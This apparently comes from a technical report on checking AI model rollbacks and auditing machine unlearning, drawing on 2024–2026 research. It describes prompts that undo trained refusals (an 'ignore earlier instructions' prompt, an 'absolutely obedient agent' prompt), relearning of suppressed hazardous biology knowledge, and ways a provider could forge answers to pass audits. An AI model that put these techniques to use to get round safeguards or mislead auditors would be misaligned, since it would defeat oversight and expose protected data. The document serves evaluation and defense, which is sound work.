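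Restoring an old checkpoint also undoes any later training. If that training taught the model to resist a particular jailbreak, the jailbreak will work again, and people who remember it can try it at once. The developer therefore needs to run its full set of safety tests on the old version, including tests it wrote after retiring that version. The old weights also have to work with the current filters, tools and machines. Moving traffic can cause further problems, even without a rollback. OpenAI (2026) reported a brief second disruption after it temporarily assigned incompatible serving capacity while dealing with a capacity shortage in February 2026.

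A rollback may not reach some business customers. Developers commonly offer a general model name, which points to whatever version they currently recommend, and dated names, which point to fixed versions. A customer that has built and tested software around one version can request it by its dated name, which is known as version pinning. If Company A changes only the version behind its general name, customers who pinned the faulty version will keep receiving it until they switch or Company A withdraws it. Withdrawing it may break their software. Customers who stayed pinned to an older version never received the faulty update.

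A model's name is weak evidence of what is running. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes how the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model with twice as many weights. The company recorded the change in its public changelog, but the old name still worked, so a customer who did not read the changelog could have missed the change. One name may also cover several models. Fortune (2025) described GPT-5 at its launch as a network of weaker and stronger models behind a router, which picks one for each request. A rollback of such a product has to cover the router and every model it can choose.

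### Checking from outside which model answers

Outsiders can compare a service's answers with those of a known model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out a method for this. An auditor sends the same prompts to both and collects several answers to each. For any two answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions where they have the same token, meaning the same word or fragment of a word. The difference between the two models is then:

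D = A(reference, reference) + A(service, service) − 2 × A(reference, service)

Here A is the average count for pairs of answers from the two named sources. If both sets of answers come from the same model, the three averages are about equal and D is close to zero. The auditor concludes that the models differ if chance would produce a D that large less than 5% of the time.

With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for alterations such as compressing the weights or adding a hidden watermark to the text. Gao and colleagues then spent less than $1 per service to test 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. Compression or a software error could also explain the difference, so this did not prove that any provider had swapped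 the model.

The reference can be answers saved from the same service at an earlier date. Someone who had collected a few hundred GPT-4o answers before 24 April 2025 could have compared them with answers from after the rollback. A clear difference would have been evidence that something, possibly only the prompt, had not returned to its earlier state. Finding no difference would have been weaker evidence that everything had, since the test misses some real changes.

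Chauvin and colleagues made this comparison cheap enough to repeat every hour. They search for prompts on which two tokens tie as the most likely next token, so the model's output varies even at the least random setting. A small change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time. The method uses five such prompts, with 50 reference samples for each and three new samples for each at every check. If the ties are exact, an unchanged model has a one in four chance of giving the same token all three times on any one prompt, but only about a one in 1,000 chance of doing so on all five.

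In tests on small open models, the method scored 0.9 at detecting changes, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.87 when the change was a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. The researchers also monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight.

If someone had recorded these ties before a faulty update, seeing them again after a rollback would be good evidence that the old weights were back. Missing ties would be harder to interpret, because a new prompt or different hardware can also break a tie. The method also cannot identify which version is running if the old one is not.

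A rollback may also be incomplete, with some requests still going to the faulty version. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, address a similar problem, in which a provider secretly sends a share of requests to a cheaper model. They run the claimed model themselves and measure how surprising it finds each answer. An answer's score is:

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / √(variance of the surprise)

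The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gave it. Honest providers use different settings, such as how much randomness they allow, which shift all the answers' scores together. The method adjusts for that shift, then counts the answers with z above 3. It flags the service if there are more of these answers than honest settings would explain.

An audit of 200 requests costs less than $0.16 in charges from the provider. Across 26 services that the researchers classified as honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. How often the method caught a substitution depended heavily on how similar the two models were. These are the detection rates when the service claimed to run Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but another model answered 10% of requests:

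| Model answering 10% of requests | Short answers, fixed settings | Long answers, provider's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Qwen release, through an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Previous Qwen release, through the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Smaller model from the same family | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% |

Verifying a rollback requires the hardest of these comparisons, because the withdrawn version is normally closely related to the restored one. Two updates of the same model may be even more alike than two Qwen releases. When a service openly added its own system prompt, the method flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, so an emergency prompt left in place could make the restored model look like the wrong one. The method also requires the claimed model's weights, which outsiders do not have for GPT-4o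 or Claude.

Other tests avoid that requirement but need a trusted service for comparison. *KBF* (2026) reports a method that compares a reseller's service with the developer's official one. The method detected all 155 substitutions in a trial across 16 services, with no false alarms in 16 control comparisons. A reseller's customer could use it to check whether the reseller had followed a rollback, but it cannot check whether the developer had rolled back, because the developer's own service is the reference.

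All of this is harder if the provider wants to mislead auditors. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites a method that used eight questions to distinguish 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy. But it also cites Cai and colleagues, who tried such tests under adversarial conditions and concluded that software-only methods are unreliable against subtle substitutions.

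### Hashes and hardware attestation

Stronger evidence requires the developer's cooperation. For example, the developer could publish a hash of each checkpoint when it enters service. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one weight produces a different string. With the common SHA-256 method, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. After a rollback, an auditor with access to the restored file could recalculate its hash and confirm that it matches the one published earlier.

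The public could not check the file's hash without the weights. The auditor would learn only that the file is the right one, but the company's machines might have loaded a different one. Developers often convert weights into different formats for different chips, and each converted file needs its own hash.

Providers can also let a checker repeat their calculations. A model normally picks among likely words using random numbers, which a program generates from a starting value called a seed. *DiFR* (2025) describes how fixing a shared seed makes the output nearly deterministic, so a checker who runs the same weights should get almost the same text. A substituted model is therefore much harder to hide than when the checker compares averages. The checker again needs a trusted copy of the weights, although an auditor could hold one on the public's behalf.

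Hardware attestation could link a checkpoint to the machine running it. Some processors can measure the software they load and sign the result with a key built into the chip. A user's program checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the measurement with a published value. If the measured software also hashes the weights before loading them, the signed result can include that hash, which identifies the checkpoint. The user then has evidence of which version a particular machine was running at a given time, without receiving the weights.

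That evidence is reliable only if the manufacturer built the chip securely and nobody has extracted the key or tampered with the machine. The user's encrypted connection must also end inside the attested system. Otherwise, the provider could show a valid attestation from one machine and answer from another. Filters, retrieval stores and prompts on other machines need separate attestations. A developer with thousands of servers would have to provide attestations for all of them before an auditor could confirm a complete rollback. The auditor would still need behavioural tests to find out whether the restored version has the fault.

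## Whether unlearning removes knowledge or suppresses it

Company A has no convenient checkpoint from before its model was trained on the discharge letters. Unlearning, a cheaper alternative to repeating the training, tries to remove the letters' influence from the existing weights. Several unlearning methods can stop a model from reproducing a text, but experiments published in 2026 suggest that these methods often leave much of the material in the weights, where further training can bring it back.

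### Exact, approximate and certified unlearning

The forget set is the data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set is the rest of the training data. In exact unlearning, the developer trains a new model from scratch on the retain set alone, so the new model holds nothing from the forget set. This is very expensive for large models. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of training GPT-4 at more than $100 million.

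Sharded training reduces the compute needed for retraining. The developer divides the data into, say, 20 shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers. If all the letters are in one shard, the developer retrains only that model, using about a twentieth of the compute needed for full retraining. The developer can save more by adding each shard's data in stages and keeping a checkpoint from before each stage. The result is still exact, but the developer must have set up the shards before training, and the saving disappears if the forget set is spread across all of them. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which is a serious handicap for language models because they need enormous amounts of text. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes exact unlearning as impractical for large language models.

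Approximate unlearning starts from the existing weights and tries to produce something close to the retrained model. Certified unlearning adds a proof of how close it gets. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the texts, so the same data can produce many different models, and the proof has to compare probabilities. Let U be the model that unlearning produces, R the model that retraining without the forget set produces, and S any set of possible models. Unlearning meets the (ε, δ) condition if, for every S:

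Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R ∈ S] + δ

Pr[R ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U ∈ S] + δ

This means that unlearning and retraining must be almost equally likely to produce a model with any given property. For example, S could contain every model that completes the patient's letter. Suppose retraining has a one-in-a-million chance of producing such a model, ε is 0.1 and δ is one in a million. Unlearning may then have a chance of at most about 2.1 in a million. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) notes that the condition becomes exact unlearning when ε and δ are both zero.

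Certified removal uses these inequalities to compare unlearning with retraining. Differential privacy, a method of limiting what a model learns from any one record, applies the same inequalities to every pair of datasets that differ by one record, as *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) explains.

If the condition holds for the weights, it also holds for anything later made from them, so further training cannot make the two cases easier to tell apart than ε and δ allow. This guarantee is much stronger than a clean set of test answers, but it is hard to obtain. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) shows that a proof covering all possible starting weights cannot guarantee that the procedure will both produce a model that performs well and take less time than retraining. The starting weights could be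 random, so a procedure that quickly turned any weights into an accurate model would also train a model from scratch faster than the fastest possible retraining, which is a contradiction. The paper argues that certified unlearning does not require a proof to cover all starting weights.

### How the main methods change a language model

The common methods for language models come with no such proof. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the forget set less likely. Developers usually combine it with ordinary training on retained text, so that the model minimises:

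L = −L_forget + L_retain

Each term on the right measures how badly the model predicts that set. Nothing limits how bad the predictions on the forget set can become, so the damage can spread to everything else. Lu and colleagues give an example from a model trained on facts about invented authors. They asked which of one author's books most clearly reflected his father's work as a radiologist. A model retrained without that author made up a plausible title, "The X-Ray of Shadows", while a model that had collapsed repeated the word "keen". The gradient-ascent objective scored the nonsense as the better result. The retrained model also gave the true answers widely varying probabilities, so pushing them all as low as possible overshoots the retrained model, which unlearning is supposed to imitate.

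Preference-style methods show the model which answers to avoid. In direct preference optimisation, the developer pairs each true answer with a refusal such as "I don't know" and trains the model to prefer the refusal. Negative preference optimisation uses only the unwanted answers and limits how far training can push the model. Lu and colleagues point out that refusals can make it obvious whose data the developer removed. If a model answered questions about every patient but one, users could guess that this patient had asked for her data to be deleted.

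Other methods disrupt the model's internal representations, the activations it computes as it processes text. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the activations at chosen layers in a random direction when the model processes forget-set text, which leaves later layers with little useful information. It keeps the activations close to their original values on other text.

All these methods adjust the old weights until the answers change, but changed answers don't show that the model has become like a retrained one. Two models that work in similar ways can often be joined by a path along which performance stays good. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (Cheng and Amiri, 2026) examined models along paths between pairs of trained models. Cheng and Amiri concluded from the straight-line paths that most approximate methods work differently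 from retraining. A survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), also cautions that stronger suppression need not mean better removal.

### Relearning speed as the criterion

An unlearned model should relearn the material no faster than a model that never saw it. In a relearning test, researchers briefly train both models on the same text and compare how quickly each improves. If the unlearned model improves faster, its weights probably still held information that helped it relearn. Relearning alone proves little, because any model will learn the text if it sees it often enough.

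Lee and colleagues used this test to show how misleading a model's answers can be. They trained a model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second one on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two agreed almost perfectly. The bilingual model now appeared from its answers to have lost its Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean for up to 500 steps, the bilingual model learned much faster. A fresh model trained only to copy the English-only model learned Korean at about the same speed as the model it copied. They found the same pattern when they removed multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract.

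Outputs alone could not distinguish the two models before the relearning test, so a developer cannot show that the material is gone just by matching a retrained model's answers. Slow relearning is weaker evidence of removal than fast relearning is of suppression, because different text or settings might bring the material back sooner. Lee and colleagues therefore tried several training speeds and reported the one that restored the most material.

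### Material that came back

A model sometimes recovers unlearned material after training on harmless text. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) used a version of Llama-2-7b-chat that had learned TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They made it unlearn ten of the authors, trained it further, and asked for the authors' full names. A model that had never seen TOFU could hardly guess these names, so any that returned without appearing in the new text must have remained in the weights.

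The researchers compared two kinds of further training. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, training on questions about other facts, such as where the authors with forgotten names were born, restored no names, even though the researchers' example includes the author's name. Training on questions that asked for the full names of different authors, in the same wording as the forgotten questions, restored the names after a few updates. SCRUB, another unlearning method, suppressed the names sooner than gradient ascent, but training on the same-format questions restored them completely.

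Yoon and colleagues found that this happened because gradient ascent had mostly suppressed the stock phrase that opened each answer and had affected the names less. Training on other authors restored the phrase, and the names came back with it. When the researchers reworded the forget set in many ways and then ran 50 unlearning steps, the names did not return in the same test. Hospital discharge letters also follow a standard layout. If Company A unlearned its letters without varying the wording, a hospital that fine-tuned the model on its own letters might accidentally restore the unlearned ones.

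Facts unlearned in one language can also survive in another. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) translated TOFU from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish and made models unlearn 1% of its fictitious authors. Before unlearning, a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned the facts in German scored 90 out of 100 on the forget set in German. Unlearning in German cut that score by 86 points, unlearning in English by 41, and unlearning in Chinese by only 3.

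Unlearning mainly changed the late layers, where the model turns its internal representation into words of a particular language. To test whether the facts were still there, Xiang and colleagues measured the typical shift that unlearning caused in the model's internal states, using facts about a different group of authors, and reversed it while the model answered. This recovered about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen2.5-7B and 90% in Gemma2-9B, without further training or access to the forgotten facts. Random shifts had a much smaller effect. The researchers chose the shift strength that recovered the most knowledge, so these figures estimate the worst case for this technique, which requires access to the model's internals.

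Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, measured how much hazardous knowledge models recovered after unlearning. They used the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons, to compare gradient ascent with their own method, LOCUS, which finds the parts of the model that the hazardous answers depend on and edits only those. After unlearning, they trained the models on 100 examples from the same field and tested them at intervals.

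| Model and unlearning method | Original accuracy | After unlearning | After 25 training steps | After 100 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, gradient ascent | 64.8% | 38.9% | 61.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, LOCUS | 64.8% | 37.8% | 44.5% | 58.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT, gradient ascent | 60.9% | 38.6% | 57.8% | 60.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT, LOCUS | 60.9% | 39.0% | 44.2% | 55.2% |
| Phi-4-mini, gradient ascent | 58.6% | 40.5% | 55.4% | 58.4% |
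| Phi-4-mini, LOCUS | 58.6% | 39.8% | 43.9% | 53.8% |

In Qwen3-8B, 25 steps restored about 85% of the accuracy that gradient ascent had removed. LOCUS slowed the recovery, but after 100 steps each of the three models had regained about three-quarters of what it had lost. Das and Roy therefore claim only to have delayed recovery, not to have permanently deleted the knowledge. Some of the improvement may have been new learning, because the tests did not include a model that had never learned the biology. The recovery curves therefore show which method delayed recovery longer, but not how much knowledge either method removed.

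The same paper shows why inspecting a model's internals may not settle the question either. The researchers trained a simple classifier to pick out the right answer from Qwen3-8B's intermediate activations. It was right more than 76% of the time in the late layers of the original model, and still about 67% to 68% in the middle layers after gradient ascent. After LOCUS, its accuracy was only about 31.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The LOCUS model still climbed back to 58.4% after further training, even though the classifier result suggested that the knowledge had been erased.

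One possible reason for all these recoveries is that a model's behaviour changes much sooner than the representations behind it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then trained them further on sequences that used only half of its rules. The other rules soon went from accounting for about half of the models' output to almost none. But when given a sequence that used those rules, the models could still apply them to predict what came next. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.

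The time it took to suppress the behaviour was inversely proportional to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, while the time it took to lose the representations was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. Halving the learning rate would therefore double the time needed to suppress the behaviour and quadruple the time needed to lose the representations. Luo and colleagues saw a similar gap in a model they trained on bilingual text and then on one language. They used ordinary further training, not an unlearning method, much as a developer might when retraining a model on better examples. A short repair of that kind is likely to end long before the model begins to lose the representations.

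### When suppression may be enough

A developer could object that this matters little if people can reach the model only through the developer's service, because users cannot retrain the weights or alter the model's internal states. If none of their prompts makes the model reveal the letter, the patient is protected even if the weights still contain it.

Showing that knowledge is suppressed is a reasonable argument that the harm has stopped, provided that the suppression withstands determined prompting. *DUET* (2026) compared two ways of keeping a model from answering questions about Harry Potter. An instruction placed before the user's message cut the model's score from 40.0 to 4.5, but a prompt telling it to ignore earlier instructions raised the score back to 37.6. When the researchers trained the same behaviour into the weights, that prompt raised the score only from 6.0 to 7.3. Other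 prompts may recover more. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which rephrased questions, translations and jailbreaks drew forgotten information out of unlearned models.

The main reply is that developers do not always keep a model's weights on their own servers. Company A released a small model made from the large one, and an intruder could steal the large one. Many developers also let customers fine-tune models that they cannot download. A provider can reject fine-tuning data about the forgotten topic, but Yoon and colleagues point out that harmless data in the same format is much harder to detect, and that rejecting it would annoy legitimate customers. The developer's own updates also involve further training, which could unintentionally restore the letter. A developer that relies on suppression therefore has to repeat its tests after every update, and cannot claim that the material is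 gone.

### Forgetting a record and losing a capability

Removing one patient's letter from a model is a different task from removing the model's ability to help with a pathogen. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) proposes the word "untraining" for undoing the influence of particular training examples, to separate it from other goals also called unlearning. The forget set for a record is the text the developer wants to remove, but for a capability it is usually a sample of texts about the subject, and the model may have learned the same things from many others.

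A model retrained without a record may still answer some questions about it correctly, and a model that has unlearned the record should then do the same. For example, if the opening lines of a discharge letter list drugs that doctors prescribe mainly for HIV, a model given those lines may infer the diagnosis rather than recall it. Tests for a record should therefore concentrate on details that the model could only have got from the record, such as the patient's name and date of birth.

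Models inferring missing knowledge is a bigger problem when the aim is to remove a capability. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes research in which language models inferred general knowledge from pieces scattered across their training data. The paper leaves open whether a dangerous capability could emerge from texts that had all passed a filter. A model that can search the web or a document collection can also look up missing facts while it answers, and a user can paste them into the prompt. Deleting the facts from a retrieval store is a separate task from removing them from the model. A developer that says a model has lost a capability has to test the model both on its own and with the tools that users will have.

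### Filtering the data before training

The most direct way to keep knowledge out of a model's weights is to remove it from the data before training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by filtering out texts relevant to biological weapons. The resulting models, which had 6.9 billion weights according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. They were more than ten times as resistant as models given the best available safeguards after training.

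A more recent method combines filtering with unlearning. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most medical documents, 20% of the text, and trained models of four sizes on the rest. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting them. They then counted how many tokens of medical research text each model had to train on before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model.

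| Method | Tokens needed, model with 113 million weights | Tokens needed, model with 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Filtering individual medical tokens | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU after training | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Filtering documents, with gradient ascent during training | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

In the largest model, the combined method required about 20 times as much further training as filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size. Applying RMU after training added little at any size. But all the models eventually caught up, and even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the tokens used in the largest model's original training.

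These numbers are much smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two experiments used different subjects, models and measures of recovery. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical writing, and some of the early improvement may come from the model learning the style of research papers. When the extended training ended, their largest model with the combined method still scored lower on medical questions than the one with filtering alone. It is unknown whether the advantage carries over to dangerous knowledge or to much larger models.

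Filtered knowledge can also return if someone trains the model on the missing data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studied three-billion-weight models trained on protein sequences instead of text. The researchers withheld viral proteins and measured how well the models' predictions ranked the results of laboratory tests. After fine-tuning on a mixture of viral and other data, the filtered model's rank correlation on viral proteins was still 0.063 below the unfiltered model's (95% confidence interval 0.033 to 0.097). When the researchers trained the filtered model on the withheld data before this fine-tuning, no measurable gap remained. This result is expected under the relearning criterion, because a model that never saw the material can still learn it.

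To use filtering, Company A would have to train a new model. It knows which batch of letters to leave out, so its task is much easier than finding every text relevant to a weapon, but it also has to look for copies elsewhere in its data. Outsiders may be unable to judge how thoroughly a developer has filtered. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that the documents published with models often omit how much data the developer filtered.

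### Distilling a suppressed model into a fresh one

A developer can also suppress the material in the old model and then train a new model, starting from random weights, to copy its outputs. Lee and colleagues tested this with several unlearning methods. The new models relearned the removed material much more slowly than the suppressed models did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The new model learns only from the old model's outputs, so it mostly doesn't pick up knowledge that those outputs don't reveal. Company A made its small model by compressing the large model's weights, which offers no such protection.

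The quality of the suppression in the teacher still affects how well the student resists relearning. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the multiplication and division it was supposed to lose. A method that trains the model to spread its guesses evenly on the forget set left the teacher with 80% and 1.3%, respectively. The RMU teacher's student was less resistant to relearning than the other teacher's student.

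Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the suppressed model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise

Here α sets how much of the old model is replaced by noise, from none at 0 to all at 1, and β sets the scale of the noise. A higher α slowed relearning, but the repair then took more compute. At its strongest setting, UNDO was about as resistant to relearning as retraining on perfectly filtered data, and it used 60% to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires the developer to check all of it.

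The results were less clear on a more realistic task. When the researchers applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B and tested it on WMDP, the model relearned more slowly but scored 4.88% lower on a test of general knowledge, and some other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original training. Gemma-2-2B has about two billion weights, far fewer than the largest deployed models.

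## How an unlearning claim is audited

Suppose Company A applies one of these unlearning methods and announces that its model has unlearned the discharge letters. The patient, who owns the data, wants her letter to be impossible to extract from the model. Company A, the provider, holds the weights, the training data and the training records, and would save money by doing less than it promised. An auditor has to judge the claim but depends on Company A for most of the evidence.

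Evidence for an unlearning claim can come from the model's outputs, its internal states, or records of how the provider trained and changed it. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey, divides verification methods into behavioural ones, which analyse a model's responses, and parametric ones, which examine its weights or quantities calculated from them. Records describe what the provider did, so an auditor has to check them separately. Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026) point out in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost* that researchers have not yet agreed on a scheme for auditing unlearning.

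### Turning guesses into a lower bound

A certified unlearning method promises to stay within a stated ε of retraining, and a larger ε is a weaker promise. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, test such promises with membership inference, which tries to work out whether a given item was in a model's training data. Their audit repeats the following round many times:

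1. The auditor sets aside a pool of data batches and picks half of them at random.
2. The auditor trains a model on the chosen half together with the retain set, then runs the unlearning method to remove the chosen half.
3. A program looks at the unlearned model's outputs and guesses which batches the model unlearned and which it never saw. It makes equal numbers of both guesses and can skip batches it is unsure about.
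4. The auditor counts the correct guesses.

If unlearning were perfect, the two groups of batches would look alike, and only about half the guesses would be right. In practice rounds with known answers, the program records how confident the model tends to be about each item after unlearning it, and how confident it tends to be when it was never trained on it. The program then checks which pattern fits the new model better.

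The arithmetic is simplest with two batches, one of them chosen. The probability of guessing correctly is then at most:

e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + 1)

The exponent is 2ε because the auditor compares two possible unlearned models, each of which may differ from the retrained model by ε. At ε = 0 the limit is 50%, and at ε = 0.1 it is about 55%. If the program were right 90% of the time over a very large number of rounds, e^(2ε) would have to be at least 9 and ε at least 1.1, which would refute a provider's claim of ε = 0.1. With more batches there are more ways to choose half of them, so good guesses can support a higher bound. To allow for luck, the researchers report the largest ε that the results rule out with 95% confidence.

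They tried the audit on a classifier that sorts photographs into 100 categories, and on a small language model that predicts Shakespeare's plays one character at a time. These are the lower bounds on ε when they chose the photographs to forget at random:

| Unlearning method | Photographs | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on retained data only | 81.5 | 16.06 |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set, then retained data | 79.5 | 0.17 |
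| Hessian-based update | 142.5 | 4.18 |
| Model clipping, a certified method | about 0 | not tested |

For uncertified methods, the bounds on ε often exceeded 50 to 60. An ε of 80 provides no useful guarantee, because some outcome could be more than 10^34 times as likely after unlearning as after retraining.

The proof for the Hessian-based method, which uses the curvature of the model's error to calculate a correction, assumes that the error is convex, meaning bowl-shaped. A neural network's error is not convex, so a provider could cite the guarantee in good faith and be badly wrong. The audit is most useful here because it can refute a guarantee without anyone having to find the flaw in the proof.

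The audit cannot establish a guarantee. It gave gradient ascent a bound of 0.17 on Shakespeare and 79.5 on photographs. Gradient ascent may have worked better on the text, or the guessing program may have been too weak to detect what remained. Model clipping scored about zero even with its target ε set to 100,000, a value at which the guarantee is meaningless.

The design of that test also meant it could not have refuted a claim of ε = 5. It used six batches, which allow 20 ways to choose three, and 100 rounds. By the paper's formula, even a program that guessed correctly in every round would have raised the bound only to about 3.2. On two simple problems that allow a tighter audit, the lower bounds for methods with a certified ε of 5 were no higher than about 1.5.

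Sarmasarkar and colleagues also had to repeat training and unlearning many times for each model. Model clipping took 1,100 runs (50 practice rounds for each of the 20 choices, plus 100 test rounds), which would be too expensive for a large language model. The audit therefore tests a method on small models and cannot show that Company A applied that method properly to its own model. It also covers only guarantees with δ = 0, whereas certified methods usually allow a small δ.

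Other researchers have designed output tests that require less of the auditor. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a stricter membership test for language models and could still detect texts that the models had supposedly unlearned (*Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*). *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026) applies a general test of whether two sets of observations come from different distributions. In *Auditing Machine Unlearning*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a general-purpose framework for systematically studying whether existing algorithms forget the data they are supposed to, but they still call reliable auditing an open challenge.

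### Questioning a language model

An auditor can also prompt a language model in several ways for the facts it was meant to forget. In *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared six unlearning algorithms using five kinds of prompt and their own method, which alters the model's activations. In one experiment, they made versions of Llama-3-8B unlearn 30 well-known people, asked about ten of those people, and scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it contained. The original model scored 0.794.

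| Unlearning method | Direct question | Told to obey every instruction | Shown related questions and answers | Activations altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | 0.456 | 0.805 | 0.804 | 0.525 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.274 | 0.157 | 0.024 | 0.538 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.588 | 0.610 | 0.673 | 0.488 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.869 | 0.861 | 0.812 | 0.941 |

For the last column, the researchers added slight random noise to the person's name in the question, measured how the model's activations changed, and fed the difference back into the model while it answered.

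Training the model to refuse seemed to work until the researchers told the model to act as an "absolutely obedient agent", which brought its score back to about the original level. The same prompt made the gradient-ascent model's answers worse, but altering its activations nearly doubled its score. An auditor who used only one of these tests could easily have wrongly passed one of the two models. The model trained with negative preference optimisation scored above the original on direct questions, so the method had apparently removed nothing.

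Reversing a question sometimes worked too. One model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books answered that the books had no character called "Headmaster of Hogwarts", but when asked who Albus Dumbledore was, it answered that he was the headmaster of Hogwarts. An auditor checking for the patient's letter should therefore give the model her name and ask for her diagnosis, and also give it the diagnosis, hospital and date and ask for her name.

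Asking a question repeatedly can expose more information than asking it once. When the refusal-trained model gave 50 varied answers to each direct question, its answers scored 0.441 on average, but the best answer to each question averaged 0.922. The researchers needed the correct answer to identify the best one. Someone who didn't already know the answer couldn't do this, so the higher figure overstates what most users would learn.

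An audit can also be too powerful. A language model turns each token of its input into a list of numbers. An auditor with access to the weights can adjust one of these lists directly until the model outputs a chosen text. The adjusted list is called a "soft token" and matches no real word. Earlier studies used soft tokens to get unlearned text out of models, which seemed to show that the text was still in the models.

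Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tried the attack on models that had never been trained on the text, using TOFU, the set of facts about invented authors. The attack needed 3.07 soft tokens on average to get the answers from a version of Llama 2 not trained on TOFU, and 2.95 from a version that had learned the facts. For versions that had unlearned them by seven methods, it needed between 3.06 and 3.40. None of the differences was statistically significant.

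A single soft token could also make a model produce 150 random characters, and ten could produce more than 400. These strings were almost certainly not in any training data, so the information must have come from the soft tokens. Adjusting soft tokens is itself a small amount of training, and the auditor has to know in advance the text it is trying to extract. The researchers warn against declaring an unlearning method ineffective on this evidence.

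To avoid this mistake, an auditor can run the same attack on a model that never saw the data. If the attack works equally well on both models, it provides no evidence about unlearning. For Company A, the comparison might be a model it trained before acquiring the hospital's letters.

A test that is too narrow causes the opposite error. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026), researchers unlearned a document until a standard checker for word-for-word recitation reported that the model had forgotten it. The model had stopped reciting the document, but it still output a secret every time they used a trigger phrase, which the checker did not test. Other texts linking the phrase to the secret had stayed in the retain set, so training on that set preserved the leak.

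### Forged answers

Tests of outputs also assume that the provider returns the model's real answers. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) shows how a provider could fake these answers. The paper uses image classifiers, which give each picture a probability for every category.

To fake the unlearning of particular pictures, the provider keeps a list of them. When an auditor submits a listed picture, the software returns the model's probabilities for another picture of the same category that was not in its training data. Every other query gets a normal answer, and the model does not change. To fake the unlearning of a whole category, such as one person's face, the provider retrains only the last layer until the model's answers about that category become uncertain, which leaves the earlier layers' representation of the face unchanged.

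The researchers tested these forgeries with three output-based checks, which used accuracy, membership inference, and differences between answers before and after unlearning. On average, 97.7% of the forgeries for particular pictures and 97.0% of those for whole categories passed. The lowest pass rate for any check on any dataset was 94.2%.

A cleverer check of the same answers would not solve the problem. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that the honest service and the forged one give to any set of possible exchanges with the auditor. For every check that uses only those exchanges:

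|Pr[accept honest service] − Pr[accept forged service]| ≤ d

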